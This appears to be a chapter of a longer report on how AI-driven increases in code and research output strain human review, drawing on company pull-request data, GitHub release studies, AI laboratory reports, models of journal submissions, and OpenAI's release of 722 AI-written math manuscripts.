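The experiments on reviewers changed one thing at a time, such as their hours or the help they received. When a whole company adopts AI tools, the number of results, the number of reviewers and the way they review change at once. The most detailed records of this come from a software company with several hundred engineers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the company, which required anonymity, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

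In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the company's code) per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests and the AI usage logs of 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

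### How much of the extra output came from AI

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, because the early adopters at this company already produced far more than their colleagues, which would make a comparison with non-users misleading. They used staggered difference-in-differences, where "staggered" means that developers start using AI in different months. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI and 26 afterwards, a 30% rise. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use has not changed go from 20 to 22, a 10% rise that presumably reflects something that affected everyone, such as the target itself. The method attributes the rest to AI, which is 1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18, or an 18% gain.

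The method fails if developers start using AI in the same month that they decide to work harder. Output was flat in the months before adoption, so developers were not already speeding up, but their habits could still have changed at the same time as adoption.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 12% to starting to use AI and a further gain to continued use. They estimate that the two together made developers about 1.5 times as productive by April 2026. Two stricter versions of the method gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these versions understate a gain that grows with use.

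The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is uncertain how much of the rest came from AI, but the reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

### Three times as many changes to review

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The next table breaks this down and converts the shares into approximate numbers, with the total for early 2025 set to 100.

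| What happened to a pull request | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it, with or without a person | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of reviews with a written comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. Commented review therefore behaved like a stage with a fixed capacity per person.

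This agrees well with the model in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, in which an institution decides on everything it receives and checks what it can. If commented reviews grow only as fast as the number of reviewers, their share should fall from 39% to 39% × 1.5 / 3.1 = 19%. The actual share was 21%. Data from one company are a weak test of the model, but they are hard to reconcile with reviewers simply becoming more efficient.

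But three commented reviews a month can't have filled anyone's working hours. The reviewers were mostly developers with their own pull requests to write, and the target counted merged pull requests but not reviews. Like the group of ten, they could have moved hours from production to review, but the target probably discouraged them from doing so. He and colleagues did not record reviewers' hours, so they cannot show how much time was available.

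A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong. But the changes also got longer. If reading time is proportional to the number of lines, doubling the number of pull requests per reviewer and increasing their median length by 74% means each reviewer needs about 3.5 times as much reading time. Reviewers probably gave each line less attention than they used to.

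Under Bartolucci and Vivo's checking threshold, a busier team would also pass more drafts unread, starting with those that look safest. The company's records do not show whether its reviewers passed the safest-looking work first. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored, about 90% of the total by the end of the study, were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

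### Delays that grew and then seemed to shrink

The number of pull requests merged rose about 2.9-fold, almost as fast as the number submitted, because the share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. If reviewers had been fully occupied at the start and had kept to their old standard, the number merged could have risen only 1.5-fold.

The records also show the waits that queueing models predict. He and colleagues measured the time from the first work on a change to its merging or closure. The 90th percentile, which the slowest tenth of changes exceed, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. A manager watching this figure could have concluded that the company had solved its review problem.

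For changes that received a commented review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slow queue, not because reviewers got faster at careful review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

AI-authored changes also took longer to review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the target was set, they took about 15% longer to get a first human review, and about 20% longer to be merged or closed after that review. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed more discussion to understand the changes, rather than that authors had more to correct. The comparison does not prove that AI caused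 the delay, because people may give AI changes that are harder to review for reasons other than size.

### What flat revert rates can show

Developers can undo a change that causes trouble with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. The share should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through.

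There are at least three possible explanations. The comments that reviewers stopped writing may rarely have prevented serious errors. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. Or more errors may have passed review without leading to reverts.

The third is possible because developers can patch an error instead of reverting the change that contains it. Suppose 10% of merged changes contain an escaped error, and developers revert one in ten of those and patch the rest. The revert rate is then 1% of merged changes. If the share with escaped errors rises to 15%, but AI makes patching so quick that developers revert only one in fifteen of those changes, the revert rate is still 1%.

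The company's bug fixes grew faster than its other work. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, the estimates imply 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, which raises their share of all pull requests from about 14% to 20%. Some of these fixes may be rework, but they may equally be repairs of old faults that nobody previously had time for. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, which could have shown which explanation is right. They also sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

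Another of their tests provides evidence against a large rise in rework. After merging an AI-authored change, an author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely to open a new feature there. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The test leaves out repairs by other people, and even its longer version misses errors that take more than two weeks to appear.

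Together, these figures are good evidence against a sudden wave of broken code, but weak evidence that the company lost little, because they miss security holes, design faults and code that becomes harder to change. Reviewing code also teaches colleagues how it works, and counting reverts would not measure the loss of that learning. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that nobody commented on. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go without human review.

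The flat revert rate is even less reassuring for research groups, because customers and automatic monitoring expose many software faults within days, while errors in research can go unnoticed for years.

### From pull requests to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub beyond merged changes to releases, the packaged versions that people can install. They distinguish three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

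Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. Their main worry was that developers adopt tools when they are about to get busy, so they applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI for packaging software. They found a lasting 23% rise in commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request. The rise was 109% for AI agents that work alongside the developer, so a busy period is unlikely to explain most of that increase.

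The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of output before it. The middle column comes from a simple model that the researchers fitted to the autocomplete figures.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, fitted model | All three generations of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 (starting point) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.55 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
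| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

With all three generations, commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs together. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

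(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. For autocomplete, A starts at 3.28 for lines of code, which gives 1.55 for files. Putting 1.55 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down the column. The formula is a version of the CES function with an elasticity σ of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti took from the wider economy.

Even if A were infinite at the first stage, the formula would give only 9.5% more releases, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete. Autocomplete has therefore already delivered nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster alone. The newer agents exceed this limit, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the agents' help with later stages. For the same reason, a tool that modestly speeds up a late stage can raise final output more than one that greatly speeds up the first.

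The researchers fitted two numbers in the model to five measurements, and they call the model highly stylised. They also assume that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people merged nearly a third of changes without human review. AI can raise output by more than the model allows if those changes work, but if many of them don't, the company's count of merged changes overstates its gain.

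### Beyond review

Among the later stages in the table, the increase shrinks most after developers open a pull request, from 150% to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Review happens in between, but so do testing, packaging and deciding what to publish, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure these separately. They did find that merged pull requests on public GitHub projects have risen well above their earlier trend since early 2025, so many of the extra changes pass review without leading to proportionally more releases.

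Counting releases may also understate the gain. A project that publishes a new version every month will show no increase, even if each version contains twice as many improvements. The figures cover only the small minority of developers in the sample who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

App stores provide a separate check. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have no time to discover them. In research, a paper that passes review still needs readers who have time to understand and use it. If readers' time is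 the next bottleneck, faster review will produce more papers but not much more work that others build on.

### What Anthropic reports

AI laboratories resemble the research pipeline more closely than ordinary software companies do, because they use their own models to develop new ones. They report this work themselves and have a commercial interest in showing that their models do useful work.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In the GitHub data, developers who adopted agents that work alongside them wrote 8.4 times as many lines but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests and published 1.2 times as many releases, which suggests how large the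 overstatement could be. Anthropic's engineers may do better than this, since they work full-time with newer models, but the eightfold increase in code isn't enough to establish that.

Anthropic gives no figures for waiting times or review depth, which would show how severe its review bottleneck is. It tested its AI code reviewer on past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

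These are natural errors that passed the checks of the time and did real damage, so the test is more relevant to escaped errors than one with artificial faults. Catching a third of them is useful, but if each line of code is as likely as before to contain such a bug, eight times the code brings eight times as many bugs, and catching a third leaves 5.3 times the original number. The extra review would have to catch seven in eight to keep the number constant. AI-written code may contain fewer bugs per line, and Anthropic believes its quality now roughly equals that of human code. The company gives no rate of false alarms, and a reviewer that often flags harmless changes would use up the human time it is meant to save. The test also covered a period when people wrote most of the code, and Claude may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

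In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. By counting errors before and after, people could check that the fixes worked without reading every line, although they could not tell from the count whether the fixes had introduced other problems.

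A research project from the same month relied on a similar measurement. Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and each of their attempts received an automatic score. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but no one had to judge each attempt. The method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. An automatic score can take over much of the reviewing within an experiment, but people still have to check whether high-scoring methods work outside it.

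### Human help before review

Review hours do not include the time people spend rescuing work in progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the six months to mid-August 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

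By the fan-out formula, such interventions reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. In the earlier example, with half an hour of review after each 4-hour run, one person could supervise nine agents. If each run also needs 10 minutes of help while it is under way, the human time per result rises to 40 minutes and the number of agents falls to seven. The time lost is probably greater, since a call for help interrupts whatever the person was doing. OpenAI's figure also covers only tasks that succeeded, and people may have spent just as long on failures.

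Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The companies define success differently, which may explain why this figure seems to conflict with OpenAI's. Anthropic counts a session only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction, while OpenAI also counts tasks that succeeded after someone stepped in. Both companies had AI systems judge the outcomes. Neither figure measures how long a person took to check the finished work.

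OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). It cautions that code and experiments are easy to count but hard to relate to research progress, and it expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. Anthropic describes a related shortage of capacity, with staff generating far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

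OpenAI's records also include an unplanned test of restricting one kind of work. On 7 August 2026, the company began requiring researchers to run Astra, its most capable model at the time, in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59% on models of Astra's class but rose by 17% on other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. The restriction was meant to improve security rather than shorten a review queue, but a laboratory that limits only one type of experiment to protect its reviewers may find that they soon have as many results of other types to read.

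## Journals and conferences: records and models of a queue that authors respond to

A journal gets its papers and most of its reviews from people it doesn't employ, so it can't tell them to slow down when submissions exceed what it can review, as a company could tell its own staff. Authors also choose where to submit partly by how a journal reviews, so the review process affects how many papers arrive. Most queueing formulas leave this out because they assume a fixed arrival rate.

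### More papers and more refusals

In April 2026 the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, published an analysis of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. The data cover five years, about two of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Submissions have risen by 42% since then, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, a news release from the editor-in-chief's university. Citing the same analysis, Steve Lawford writes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that the growth was largely in papers with substantial AI-written text. Editors were much more likely to reject these papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection.

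Desk rejection spared the reviewers much of the extra work. The average submission received only 1.5 reviews, and the 2,519 reviewers wrote about four reviews each over five years. But the editors had to read enough of each paper to reject it. The editors also found that more than 30% of reviews now contain some AI-written text, and that these reviews are harder to read and pay less attention to data.

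One journal's figures before and after ChatGPT can't show how much of the rise AI caused. The number of published papers grew by 4% to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century, and the same growth since late 2022 would account for an increase of 15% to 20%. The editors also used software to detect AI text, and such software can misjudge individual papers.

Reviewers have become harder to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a 2026 report by the publishing technology company Silverchair, based on eight years of data from a major submission system. Invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Editors therefore needed 4.5 invitations to find one reviewer, up from 2.3. The total number of reviews stayed about the same, since twice as many invitations were accepted at about half the rate. The trend began before AI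 could write papers. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Review capacity can also grow quickly. The organisers of AAAI-26, the conference that gave every paper an AI review, reported nearly 29,000 submissions and a programme committee that had tripled to 28,000 people.

Whether review capacity keeps up with submissions depends on where the extra papers come from. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a research community simulated with language models, in which submissions grow because new researchers join and because authors resubmit rejected papers. New researchers can also review. After ten years of population growth, active reviewers wrote an average of 2.07 reviews each, compared with 2.25 in a community without that growth. Resubmissions add work without adding reviewers. An AI tool that lets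 the same researchers write more papers would have a similar effect.

### Why inaccurate review attracts more papers

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a prestigious journal with room for a fixed share of all papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. Submitting has a cost, which includes the delay before an author can publish elsewhere. An author submits only if

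value of publication × chance of acceptance ≥ cost of submitting

If publication is worth five times the cost, a 20% chance is enough. The journal accepts every paper whose review score exceeds a threshold chosen to exactly fill its pages.

When reviews are accurate, authors expect weak papers to be rejected and are less likely to submit them. When scores depend more on luck, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them. The next table shows the model's solutions for a journal with room for 20% of all papers. In these calculations, authors judge the quality of their own papers with a typical error as large as the spread in quality between papers.

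| Value of publication | Lowest chance worth trying | Papers submitted if reviewers' errors are as large as the spread in quality | Papers submitted if their errors are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| 10 times the cost | 10% | 74% | 90% |

The journal publishes the same number of papers in all four cases, but reviewers have about 65% more work in the last case than in the first. The results depend only on the ratio of the value of publication to the cost of submitting, so an AI tool that halved the cost would have the same effect as doubling the value.

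An increase in submissions can lead to further submissions if the heavier load makes reviews less accurate. This can happen because editors have to ask their best reviewers for more reviews or turn to less qualified people. In one of Bergstrom and Gross's examples, reviewers' errors increase in step with the number of papers. When publication is worth five times the cost, about 51% of papers are submitted to the journal. If the value of publication doubles, the share would rise to 69% if reviewers' errors stayed the same, but it settles at about 74% because the extra load makes reviews less accurate.

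In this example the loop adds 5 percentage points and then stops. In *Will anyone review this paper?*, an earlier version of the article, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) noted that the loop could in principle continue until every author submits every paper, but they considered this unlikely.

The link between reviewing load and accuracy is the least certain part of the argument. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two independent panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. The conference had five times as many submissions by the second experiment, in 2021, but the rate of disagreement was the same. Chance therefore played no larger part in decisions, possibly because the conference had recruited more reviewers. Disagreement doesn't measure every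 kind of error, however, since the panels might agree more often if all the reviewers stopped checking proofs.

Waiting times affect submissions too. Economists normally send a paper to only one journal at a time, so a slow decision delays their next attempt. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie 2026) treats this delay as one of the burdens of submitting. A growing queue therefore discourages some submissions, and the backlog may level off where the simpler formulas predict endless growth. But if a journal hires reviewers and halves its waiting time, submitting becomes more attractive, and new papers use up some of the added capacity.

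### Papers that return after rejection

A rejected paper usually goes to another journal, where new reviewers start from the beginning. In an example from Bergstrom and Gross, replacing one prestigious journal with several of equal rank raises the quality of published papers but gives reviewers more work. Authors have more chances, so the same papers circulate for longer. Inaccurate reviews make this worse because authors learn little about their paper's quality from a rejection, so they try again.

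In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. They submit only the best papers, just enough to fill the journals' pages, and resubmit each one until it is accepted. Their decisions to submit therefore determine which papers are published, and reviewers' rejections only deter authors from submitting weaker papers. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, the weakest of the submitted papers has a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal and needs five submissions on average.

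Bergstrom and Gross therefore suggest that journals pass along their reviews of rejected papers, and that editors judge more revisions without asking reviewers again. Some journals already pass along such reviews, including *PLOS Biology*, which published their article.

### How cheaper papers can reduce verified knowledge

Bergstrom and Gross's loop depends on a growing number of submissions. Peter Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* describes a problem that can arise even when the number of researchers is fixed and the editor makes the best possible use of reviewers' time.

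Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts. She announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Achim measures the outcome as "verified value", the expected scientific contribution that review establishes. Researchers try to maximize this value minus the resources used to produce the paper.

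An editor who could see quality would divide reviewers' time so that the last hour spent on each paper established equally much. Strong researchers' work is more likely to survive scrutiny, so it would usually get more time. But if ambitious papers get the more valuable reviews, weak researchers have a reason to write papers that look ambitious. They refrain only as long as

gain from imitating a strong researcher ≤ extra cost of producing the larger paper

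AI lowers the cost on the right. Suppose the cost equals the square of a paper's scope, and the editor expects a scope of 1 from weak researchers and 2 from strong ones. Imitating a strong researcher then costs a weak one an extra 4 − 1 = 3, which deters weak researchers as long as they would gain no more than 3. If AI cuts production costs to a quarter, the extra cost falls to 0.75. To restore it to 3, the editor has to demand a scope of 3.6 from strong researchers. In Achim's worked version, planned review time is scope times depth, so reviewing each ambitious paper as thoroughly as before takes 1.8 times as long. If production costs fall to a hundredth of their original level, the required scope is 17 and review takes almost nine times as long. Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, deterring imitation that offers a fixed gain eventually takes more reviewer time than any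 budget allows.

The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny than they deserve and other papers more. If a further assumption about how quality affects verified value holds, then as production costs approach zero, review becomes equally likely to succeed for every paper she assigns, whatever its quality.

A simplified example shows what is lost as a result. Suppose 80% of strong researchers' ideas are sound, compared with 20% of weak researchers' ideas. A review of r hours confirms a sound idea with probability 1 − e^(−r), and reviewers volunteer a total of 2 hours for each pair of papers, one from a strong researcher and one from a weak researcher.

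| | Hours on the strong paper | Hours on the weak paper | Sound ideas confirmed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor can see quality | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Both papers get equal review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Equal review, after reviewers cut their hours | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The last row adds the volunteer reviewers' response. Achim assumes that they offer more time when an average hour of review establishes more. In the example, the burden of another hour grows in proportion to the hours they already give, so they cut back from 2 hours to 1.85. Confirmed ideas fall by about 15% in total.

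None of this happens if the editor can see quality. She then has no imitators to deter, so she doesn't have to change how she divides review time when papers become easier to produce. Easier production can only make more projects worth doing, and verified knowledge and reviewers' hours rise or stay the same. The loss occurs because the editor can't see quality, so limiting the number of papers would not by itself prevent it.

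Achim's result holds only once production is cheap enough, and nobody has measured that point. Before that point, cheaper production may increase verified knowledge. Past it, the decline in verified knowledge can stop once the editor treats all papers alike, or continue under further conditions. Society may still gain overall because research costs less to produce.

Some of the assumptions fit journals poorly. Every researcher in the model wants thorough review, but someone submitting a faulty paper may hope for a careless referee. In the worked version, reviewers never confirm a false idea, so no errors escape review. Achim does cite evidence that sophisticated writing is losing its value as a sign of quality. It goes with a lower chance of later publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but a higher chance among those written without it. This supports the general mechanism, although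 it concerns writing style and not scope.

### Charging for submissions

A fee that rises with a paper's scope could replace the deterrent that AI removes. In the example where production costs fall to a quarter of their original level, charging 2.25 more for an ambitious paper would raise the extra cost of imitation back to 3. In Achim's example with two types of researcher, such fees restore the result an editor would achieve if she could see quality, if production costs are low enough.

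Journals typically charge the same fee for every paper, so this remedy is untested. A flat fee affects whether researchers submit, but not which kind of paper they imitate. Fourie examined 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68% charged, compared with 2% of the 50 lowest-ranked.

Because the fees are concentrated at top journals, authors deterred by a fee can submit to a cheaper journal. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports. The authors who pay are those who value the attempt most, not necessarily those with the best papers. Bergstrom and Gross suspect that if only one journal raised its fee, it would lose strong authors, who are accepted often enough elsewhere and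 have little to gain from reduced competition.

A submission fee also does not necessarily pay for much reviewing. If a journal charges $143 and sends half of its submissions to three referees each, the average submission needs 1.5 reports, so the fee covers about $95 per report. *California Management Review* introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026 after finding that its limits on submissions were not enough, but it is too early to judge the effect.

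### Limiting submissions per author

Other journals and archives ration the number of papers, much as a laboratory might limit its own unfinished work. Lawford lists several recent rules.

| Venue | Limit | Start |
|---|---|---|
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions per author in any 24 months | Already in force |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | A yearly quota per author | July 2026 |
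| arXiv | Two submissions a month per submitter, and three active at once | October 2026 for the monthly limit |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year per author, with no more than two desk rejections | January 2027, after a pilot |
| ICLR | Limits per author | 2027 conference |

In Lawford's model, a quota improves the papers that reviewers see because authors submit their best. Suppose each author has ten papers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers have time for an average of two papers per author.

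| Rule | Average value of the papers reviewed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers take two of each author's papers at random | 0.50 |
| Each author may submit two | 0.86 |
| A fee that affects all authors equally | 0.90 |
| A fee that affects half the authors twice as strongly | 0.80 |

A fee does best if it affects everyone equally, since authors with an unusually good set of papers can submit more than two. But if half the authors find the fee twice as burdensome, perhaps because their universities don't pay it, that half submits nothing and the others submit four papers each. If AI lets everyone write 20 papers instead of ten, and the extra papers are as good as the earlier ones, the average value under the quota rises to 0.93 with no extra work for reviewers.

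Authors must also be able to rank their own papers. Lawford cites a study of the International Conference on Machine Learning in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than review scores did. Authors are worse at judging a paper's absolute chance of acceptance, and that chance matters more than the ranking when they decide whether to pay a fee. At another large computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 25%.

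*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) objects that limits offer at best marginal relief, because authors near their quota can take their names off less important papers and let co-authors submit them. It argues for penalizing weak submissions or rewarding restraint instead. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* argues that even removing a few papers at random can help if accuracy is sensitive enough to load, because better decisions on the remaining papers more than make up for the loss. Most of the limits in the table began in or after July 2026, so their effect on review quality is still unknown.

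### Paying reviewers

Journals that don't pay reviewers can't attract more of them by raising wages. Bergstrom and Gross argue that payment could break the loop they describe, because a journal could hire enough good reviewers to keep its reviews accurate as submissions grow. They cite recent trials in which modest payments sped up review, at least in the short run. The trials don't show whether payment would keep reviews accurate under a growing load. Payment could also backfire if people who now review out of duty consider the fee too low for their effort. Fourie found some form of referee payment at only ten of the 500 economics journals.

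Achim considers a full market in which researchers buy reviewers' time. If they pay for every hour their papers need, weak researchers bear the full cost of claiming extra scrutiny, and cheaper production increases the total benefit. Such a market is also untested, and it would require contracts that reward careful work, which payment by the hour or per report does not.

### Screening before review

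Editors can reduce reviewers' workload by rejecting more papers without review. In Bergstrom and Gross's model of a single journal, this practice, called desk rejection, also gives readers better papers and leads authors to waste fewer submissions. These benefits shrink as editors' first impressions become less accurate.

Journals that share reviewers have less reason to desk-reject papers, because each journal gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while the loss of reviewers' time affects all of them. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to desk-reject too few papers.

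Authors can also send a desk-rejected paper straight to another journal. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulates business journals. The highest-ranked desk-reject 70% of submissions, and authors may try three journals of the same rank before moving down. If each decision is independent, a paper still has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of reaching reviewers at that rank, and editors make 2.2 desk decisions about it on average. Real editors probably agree more often, which would make their screening more effective. Jiang finds that researchers who adopt AI early benefit at first, but acceptance rates fall sharply as submissions increase, and academics who do not yet have permanent posts suffer most.

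Achim shows that better information about quality before review raises both verified knowledge and the time reviewers volunteer, and that it becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce. Both results require that authors can't manipulate the information. Signs of AI writing may help the editors of *Organization Science* for now, but authors can remove them by rewriting the text or using a better model. Evidence about how the authors did the research may be harder to fake.

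Automated checks of calculations, code and formal proofs instead reduce the time each review takes. In Achim's model, they also encourage people to review, because reviewers can establish more in each hour. They do not stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, so a journal that adopts them still needs a way to tell the two apart.

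## Case reports from mathematics, software security and a genomics laboratory

Automated checks should save reviewers the most time in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, many with proofs in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

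### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI did not wait for journals to review the manuscripts and left the checking to any mathematician willing to do it. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 15 years to check them all. A hundred specialists could finish in seven weeks if any of them could check any manuscript. But the subjects range from number theory to mathematical physics (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*), and few people can check work in more than one or two of them.

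OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 of the remaining 719. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons for the revisions.

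Together, the withdrawals and revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That rate would be low if mathematicians had read all of them closely, but there appears to be no public count of how many they have read. If they have read a tenth, the rate is almost a quarter. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). The 11 OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes fit his expectation, because their main conclusions held after corrections, though they were not necessarily part of this release.

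OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by the group, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process and said that people need time to understand the work.

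Readers also have to decide which manuscripts to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He read them because they came from OpenAI. A company's reputation can therefore help readers decide what to read, but it doesn't help them choose among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

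Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without the failures, outsiders can't tell how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof, which a reviewer needs to know to decide how carefully to read the next one. OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

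### What a Lean proof saves a reviewer

Mathematicians had trouble reviewing long proofs even before AI began writing them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

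To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem statement, and a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program then checks each step. If it accepts the proof, nobody has to search for sign errors.

Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove the famous open conjecture that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. She means that above any number N there is a p such that "p is prime and p + 2 is prime". If she mistakenly writes "if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime", the statement becomes trivial, because any p that isn't prime satisfies it. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the conjecture would still be open.

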